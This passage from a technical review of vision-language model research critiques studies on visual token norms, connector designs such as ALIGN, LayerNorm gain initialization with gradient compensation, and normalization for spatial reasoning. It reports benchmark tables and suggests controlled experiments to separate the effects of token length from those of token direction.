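Masry and colleagues trained four connectors with Llama-3.2-3B on the same data and tested them on nine document benchmarks. In another test, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every entry of the encoder's output.

| Connector | Average score | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiver Resampler | 50.68 | |
| Ordinary network (MLP) | 53.06 | 27.52 |
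| Ovis-style visual table | 54.72 | |
| ALIGN | 58.81 | 57.14 |

(A Perceiver Resampler uses attention to condense the encoder's vectors into a fixed number of outputs.)

ALIGN scored highest on all nine benchmarks. Its lead over the ordinary network was largest on questions about tables, at 9 to 10 points, and smallest on extracting information from forms, at 1 to 2 points. These results show that visual tokens can work well with norms no larger than those of word tokens.

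These comparisons don't show that matching the norms of text embeddings caused the improvement, because ALIGN also adds two normalization layers, initial weights taken from the language model, and a large matrix, W₂. With 128,000 words and 3,072 entries per word, W₂ has about 393 million weights, more than a tenth of the language model's size. Testing an ordinary network with its outputs rescaled to text norms would separate the effect of the norms from that of mixing text embeddings.

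The noise test has the same problem. Masry and colleagues attribute ALIGN's robustness to the convex hull. But if their SigLIP encoder produces vectors of about the length that Li and colleagues measured, 72, then the noise, at length 102, is longer than the signal and would make the vectors about 1.7 times as long. ALIGN's normalization layers remove that increase. The ordinary network, as Masry and colleagues describe it, has no normalization layer and would pass much of the increase on. Adding one to the ordinary network would show how much of the robustness comes from the mixture.

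The language model was also trained in all three stages, so it had ample opportunity to adapt to mixtures. In the first two stages the whole model was trained, presumably including the embedding table, so the text embeddings could have changed in ways that let their mixtures represent images better. A frozen language model would give a stricter test of whether mixtures are easier to interpret than ordinary visual tokens.

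Representing every patch as a mixture of words may lose some detail. Masry and colleagues tested this with partly covered text, where the model must restore the hidden words from the visible parts of their letters. ALIGN beat the ordinary network by 10 points on the hard version and 14 on the easy one. But in two examples of failure, it read the place name "Llanengan" as "Llanongan" and "Gorden" as "Garden". Masry and colleagues suggest that ALIGN favours common tokens over rare ones. That explains "Garden" better than "Llanongan", which isn't a common word either.

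Blank areas of a page have no obvious word to match. For these patches, the connector gave the highest weights mainly to punctuation marks. The mixture is therefore partly a code that the model learns during training, and the words and punctuation marks in it don't always keep their usual meaning.

All nine benchmarks use documents, charts or images with text, so much of what the model has to recognize is already words. Photographs would be a harder test, because no single token stands for the exact shade of a wall or the angle of an arm.

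## Controlled experiments: rescaling visual tokens

A controlled experiment can test whether visual tokens with large norms do any harm by training the same model once with large norms and once with small ones. Comparing finished models can't show this, because they differ in too many other ways. Li and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both ran such experiments and report better average scores with small norms, but both experiments also changed something besides the norms.

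### A LayerNorm that starts at text length

Li and colleagues add one LayerNorm between the connector and the language model, and set its gain so that visual tokens start out as long as the average text embedding. If T is the mean norm of the text embeddings and D is the number of entries per vector, the starting gain is

$$g_{\mathrm{init}} = \frac{T}{\sqrt{D}}$$

A LayerNorm's output has length √D before the gain is applied, so setting the gain to T/√D gives a vector of length T. For Qwen2.5-7B, T is 0.80 and √D is 59.9, so the gain is 0.013. For Llama-3.2-3B, the gain is 0.020. The layer's bias starts at zero.

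This layer reduces the visual tokens' norms and makes them nearly equal, whereas an ordinary connector can produce tokens with very uneven norms, as in LLaVA-1.5.

Training the layer can also change the tokens' directions, because the bias adds the same vector to every visual token. In the model with the small starting gain, the bias entries had an average magnitude of 0.0152 after the first training stage. The bias has 3,072 entries, so its length is at least 0.84, while the rest of each token has a length of about 2.3. The bias alone would give two otherwise unrelated visual tokens a cosine of 0.12. With a gain near 1, the tokens have lengths over 50, and a bias of the same size would hardly affect their directions.

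### Whether a small gain starves the vision side

Training works backwards from the loss. It computes how the loss would respond to a small change in the language model's input, then passes this gradient back through the added layer to the connector and, in the second stage, to the vision encoder. If x̂ is the normalized token before the gain and y is the layer's output, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\hat x}\mathcal{L} = g \odot \nabla_y\mathcal{L}$$

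If the gradient at y stays the same, a gain of 0.013 therefore makes the gradient 75 times smaller than a gain of 1 would. Li and colleagues argue that this prevents supervision from reaching the vision encoder.

Li and colleagues' solution, Global Weight Compensation, leaves the forward calculation unchanged and divides the gradient at x̂ by the average size of the gain's entries. A gradient of 1 at the layer's output shrinks to 0.013 at x̂, and the division restores it to about 1. The division multiplies the gradient by a larger factor when the gain is smaller, and they cap that factor at 1,000.

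In a pre-norm model, however, the gradient at y depends on the length of y. The first attention sublayer receives a normalized copy of y, so only changes in y's direction affect its output. A sideways change of 0.1 turns a vector of length 0.8 by 7 degrees, but a vector of length 60 by only 0.1 degrees. The gradient from this sublayer is therefore about 75 times larger for the short token, which cancels the effect of the small gain.

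The gradient shrinks along the residual stream. After the first layers add updates of length 5 or so, a token that started at length 0.8 is a small part of the sum, so changing it has little effect on the input to later layers. But compensation enlarges both parts of the gradient by the same factor, even though only one of them was too small. Li and colleagues note that gradients may oscillate with their method and call for more stable methods.

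The optimizer may matter even more. Li and colleagues don't name the optimizer they used, but LLaVA's training code uses AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so it would take almost the same steps if every gradient in the connector became 75 times smaller. Rounding, limits on the overall gradient size and changes in the gain during training could have some effect, but the connector and encoder should still learn at close to the normal speed.

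### Why the default gain stays near 1

With the default gain of 1, visual tokens in the Llama model are about 55 long, so training would have to shrink the gain about fiftyfold to match the length of text tokens. In the first stage, the average gain fell only to 0.96, whereas it doubled to 0.04 when the gain started at 0.02. Li and colleagues conclude that optimization did not start effectively from the default gain.

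The absolute changes don't support that conclusion. The default gain fell by 0.039 on average, and the small gain rose by 0.020. The biases ended with average magnitudes of 0.0175 and 0.0152, respectively. The two layers therefore learned similar amounts, but a change of a few hundredths is large for a gain of 0.02 and negligible for a gain of 1.

The learning rate also limits how far the gain can move. The first stage has about 2,200 steps (558,000 samples in batches of 256), and its learning rate peaks at 0.001 before a cosine decay. With AdamW, a weight typically moves by no more than about the learning rate in each step. Even if every step went in the same direction, the gain could move by only about 1.1, barely enough to get from 1 to 0.02. In the second stage, the language model's learning rate is a hundred times lower. Li and colleagues are therefore right that the starting gain matters,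 since ordinary training from a gain of 1 would probably not reach short tokens even if they were better.

The small gain doesn't keep the lengths matched either. After it doubles, visual tokens are a little over twice as long as text embeddings. As the gain rose, visual tokens turned more slowly from layer to layer, until the trend levelled off. Li and colleagues infer that perfectly matched update rates might not be optimal. But the gain could also have grown without benefiting the model, through the right-angled gradient steps described for the connector's weights.

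### Benchmark results

Li and colleagues trained both language models with a SigLIP encoder in three ways: without the added layer, with it, and with both the layer and gradient compensation. Seven of the nine benchmarks use images. The other two, HellaSwag and MMLU, use only text. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

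| Benchmark | Llama, no layer | Llama, layer | Llama, layer + comp. | Qwen, no layer | Qwen, layer | Qwen, layer + comp. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 71.4 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 76.8 | 75.6 | 77.7 |
| MM-Star | 37.7 | 41.2 | 41.2 | 50.3 | 48.1 | 50.6 |
| POPE | 88.1 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 42.9 | 47.3 | 45.6 | 56.7 | 59.5 | 58.3 |
| OCRBench | 40.7 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
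| ScienceQA | 79.0 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 82.2 | 82.9 |
| AI2D | 60.2 | 63.2 | 61.9 | 73.7 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| HellaSwag | 66.0 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 71.6 |
| MMLU | 45.2 | 53.2 | 51.6 | 71.0 | 71.1 | 71.7 |
| Average | 59.0 | 62.0 | 61.3 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 69.4 |

On the seven image benchmarks alone, the layer raises Llama's average from 60.0 to 62.7 without compensation and to 62.0 with it. Qwen's average falls from 67.8 to 67.6 without compensation and rises to 68.8 with it. Of these benchmarks, Llama improves most on OCRBench and SEED-Bench-2-Plus, which both test text-heavy images. The score on POPE, which checks whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, hardly changes.

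Llama improves without compensation, while Qwen needs it. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the vanishing gradient. But the two models start with similar gains, which by their reasoning should weaken the gradient 51-fold in Llama and 75-fold in Qwen. It is hard to see why a 75-fold reduction would stall training when a 51-fold reduction does no apparent harm, or why Llama would do slightly worse once compensation removes the reduction.

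Chance may explain part of the pattern. Li and colleagues used the same random seed, 42, for every experiment, so the table shows no variation between training runs. MM-Star has 1,500 questions, so a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Comparisons between the three Qwen models are somewhat more precise because all three answered the same questions, but another seed could still shift each score. Qwen's 0.2-point gain on MM-Star with compensation is too small to distinguish from chance, and its average gain of 0.9 points is also uncertain.

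The 3.0-point gain for Llama is harder to dismiss, especially since every benchmark improved at least slightly. But all nine scores come from the same model, so one unusually good or bad training run could move them together. Three or four runs per condition would resolve much of this uncertainty.

### Text ability

The largest gain in the table is on MMLU, where Llama's score rises by 8 points. Li and colleagues take the text results as a sign of a "more holistically capable model". But an MMLU question contains no visual tokens, so the slow change in their direction can't affect the answer directly. The added layer must have raised the score by changing how the second stage of training updated the language model's weights.

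The most likely explanation is that the model with the added layer lost less of its text ability during multimodal training. Li and colleagues don't give scores for the language models before that training, but Meta lists 63.4 on MMLU for the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with five worked examples in each prompt. If the scores are comparable, the ordinary model lost about 18 points and the model with the added layer lost about 10. In that case, the layer prevented part of the loss but did not make the model better at text than it was before.

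Visual tokens with large norms might cause more forgetting because the language model has to change its weights more to accommodate them. Measuring how far the weights moved from their original values in each run would test this.

The HellaSwag results don't fit this explanation well. Llama gained 8 points on MMLU without compensation but almost nothing on HellaSwag, while Qwen gained 3.2 points on HellaSwag and almost nothing on MMLU. Less forgetting should usually help on both tests. Qwen may have had little to lose on MMLU, and Llama little to lose on HellaSwag, but the differences could also be chance variation between single runs.

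*The Dominance of Text Space* (2026) describes another way to protect text ability, Anchor-Preserving Projection, which regularizes the connector so that fine-tuning preserves the geometry of the text embedding space. In tests on eight cross-modal tasks and three text benchmarks, the method preserved text ability, including on MMLU, and reduced object hallucination more than standard fine-tuning did. These results suggest that the connector can influence how much a language model forgets. They don't show that long tokens cause the forgetting, because the method constrains more of the geometry than token length.

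### Separating length from the rest of the layer

Li and colleagues also trained a model whose added LayerNorm started with the default gain. They report its parameters after the first stage but no benchmark scores. Those scores would be the most useful missing result. This model has the same added layer as the model with short tokens, and its token lengths are equally uniform, but its visual tokens are about fifty times as long as text embeddings. If it performed as well as the model with short tokens, matching text length could not be the reason for the improvement.

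A full test would vary the average length and the evenness of the lengths independently.

| Design | Average length | Lengths within an image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary connector | Long | Uneven |
| Ordinary connector, output multiplied by a fixed small number | Short | Uneven |
| LayerNorm with its gain fixed at 1 | Long | Nearly equal |
| LayerNorm with its gain fixed at 0.02 | Short | Nearly equal |

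Li and colleagues mainly compare the first row with a trainable version of the last, which changes both properties at once. Comparing the first row with the second would isolate the effect of shortening, and comparing it with the third would isolate the effect of equalizing the lengths.

The gains in this test have to stay fixed because a trainable gain also changes how fast the layer learns. With AdamW, a step of 0.001 changes a gain of 0.02 by 5 percent but a gain of 1 by 0.1 percent. A layer with small gains can therefore change their relative sizes, and so the direction of the visual tokens, about fifty times as fast. Its bias has more influence on direction for the same reason. Llama's improvement could therefore come from faster learning of direction rather than from shorter tokens.

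Extra capacity is a less likely explanation, because the LayerNorm has only two parameters per entry, or 6,144 in the Llama model, compared with the language model's 3 billion weights. The layer mainly adds the ability to divide each token by its own length, which the connector can't do as exactly.

### Calibration inside the language model

Huang and colleagues, who proposed the Modality Integration Rate, tried to reduce the gap throughout the language model, not only at its input. Their calibration layers multiply each entry of a visual token by a learned scale and add a learned shift, with separate values for every layer of the language model. The scales start at 1 and the shifts at 0, so the calibration layers have no effect at first. A language model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per vector would need about 262,000 new parameters.

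Scales below 1 can shorten visual tokens gradually. For example, a scale of 0.95 at each of 32 layers would reduce the connector's original output to 19 percent of its length. Unlike a LayerNorm, scales can't equalize the tokens' lengths, because a vector twice as long as another stays twice as long after both pass through the same scales. The shifts instead move all visual tokens by the same amount, for example towards the average text vector.

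The Modality Integration Rate depends on the tokens' length, direction and spread, so either shorter tokens or different directions can lower it. A lower score after calibration therefore doesn't show which change helped the model. Training one version with only the scales and another with only the shifts would partly answer this, but scales that differ between entries also change a token's direction.

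### Normalization and spatial questions

Qi and colleagues normalized visual tokens to improve spatial reasoning. Shuffling the visual tokens had barely hurt LLaVA-1.5, so they suspected that large norms were obscuring positional information. As explained earlier, their argument about rotary position embedding doesn't hold in a pre-norm model, but normalization could still help for another reason.

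They retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B with its original data and two-stage recipe, but used RMS normalization to bring visual tokens close to the length of text embeddings. They write that they normalized the vision encoder's outputs, so it is unclear whether they did this before or after the connector. If before, the connector could make the tokens long again.

Another model combined normalization with features from layers 12, 16, 20 and 24 of the CLIP encoder. LLaVA normally takes its features from a single late layer, and Qi and colleagues expected earlier layers to contain more local spatial detail.

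For the main test, Qi and colleagues generated 500 images of simple coloured shapes, with two to six objects in each, and asked 3,000 questions about them. Some questions concern absolute position, such as "What color is at the bottom of the image?", and others concern relative position, such as whether the circle is below the square. The table shows the accuracy they report in the March 2025 version of their preprint, which they have since rewritten.

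| Objects named by | Position | LLaVA-1.5 | Normalized | Normalized, with intermediate features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | Absolute | 79.6 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| Color | Relative | 37.0 | 42.4 | 47.2 |
| Shape | Absolute | 78.6 | 79.0 | 82.2 |
| Shape | Relative | 34.4 | 32.8 | 40.8 |
| Color and shape | Absolute | 70.8 | 71.8 | 80.2 |
| Color and shape | Relative | 39.4 | 41.8 | 50.6 |
| All questions | | 56.6 | 59.3 | 64.8 |

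Normalization alone accounts for 2.7 points of the 8.2-point gain, and adding the intermediate features accounts for the other 5.5. Qi and colleagues did not report a model with the intermediate features alone, so the features might have helped just as much without normalization.

Each of the six categories has 500 questions, so normalization produced 80 more correct answers overall. Of these, 69 came from questions that name objects only by color. On questions that name objects only by shape, the normalized model gave six fewer correct answers. If large token norms obscured position, reducing them should help with both kinds of question, because both depend on where the objects are. Normalization may instead have made the model better at recognizing colors. Asking for the color of a single object, without mentioning position, would test this.

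The scores on relative position are hard to interpret. Guessing would score about 50 percent on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, but the original model scored only 34 to 39 percent. Either many of these questions had more than two possible answers, or the results were lowered by something other than spatial ability, such as a bias towards one answer or strict scoring.

Normalization had mostly small effects on standard benchmarks. Scores on VQAv2 and GQA, which test general questions about images, each rose by 0.6 points, and the POPE score did not change. The score on CV-Bench 2D, which covers counting and spatial relations, rose from 56.6 to 59.9, or about 48 more correct answers on about 1,400 questions. Adding the intermediate features then lowered the CV-Bench 2D score to 58.7 but raised the other three slightly.

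The two changes seem to work differently, since they had opposite effects on attention. Normalization spread text tokens' attention more evenly over the image. Adding the intermediate features made attention less even than in the original model, with an entropy score of 0.72 on the synthetic images, yet this version had the highest accuracy. Qi and colleagues suggest that the normalized model searches the image for positional information, while the intermediate features already contain it. Accuracy rose with both changes, so the evenness of attention by itself seems a poor guide to how well a model uses an image.

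Qi and colleagues call their normalization a brute-force match to text norms and say it may be too simple. They suggest that larger norms might help with three-dimensional tasks, which they did not test. The experiment therefore gives limited support for reducing visual token norms on two-dimensional tasks, but it does not support the idea that large norms suppress positional information.

### Swapping words into the image

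Shanbhag and colleagues changed individual visual tokens in PaliGemma-3B without retraining the model. For each of 100 samples, they chose eight meaningful words from the image's caption. For each word, they found the closest visual token by cosine similarity at the language model's input and replaced it with the word's text vector. They left all other visual tokens unchanged.

Attention to the replaced positions rose throughout the model. After the swap, it was mostly between 0.0005 and 0.0015 in early layers, below 0.001 in intermediate layers, and between 0.002 and 0.004 in late layers. Even at 0.004 each, the eight positions together would receive 3.2 percent of the attention.

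Shanbhag and colleagues argue that the swap preserves meaning, so the increase must come from the difference between visual and text vectors. In their view, visual tokens already have a developed meaning when they arrive and need little processing, while text embeddings still need context and therefore attract attention.

But the swap probably doesn't preserve meaning. The closest of 1,024 visual tokens can still have a low cosine similarity with the word, and it may come from a patch that doesn't show the object. If the caption was part of the prompt, each chosen word appeared twice, and language models often attend to earlier copies of the same word. A text vector might also attract attention just because it differs from the hundreds of visual tokens around it. Inserting an unrelated word, or a visual token from another image, would help separate these effects.

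The swap changes both length and direction. PaliGemma is built on Gemma, which lengthens its text embeddings before the first layer, so the replacement vectors may or may not have been shorter, depending on whether the swap came before or after that step. But the first attention sublayer receives normalized vectors, so an increase there would have to come almost entirely from direction. In later layers, length could matter too, because a long vector keeps more of its original direction.

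To separate the effects of length and direction, one could rescale the original visual token to the text vector's length in one run, and insert the text vector at the visual token's length in another. If attention rose only when the direction changed, the length gap would not be responsible.

Position in the sequence also seems to matter. Shanbhag and colleagues found that text tokens in their usual places received an average attention of 0.0047 to 0.0061 from the final token. The words they inserted among the visual tokens received less, even in late layers, although the two averages may not cover the same tokens. If the difference is real, a text vector attracts less attention in an image position than text usually does.
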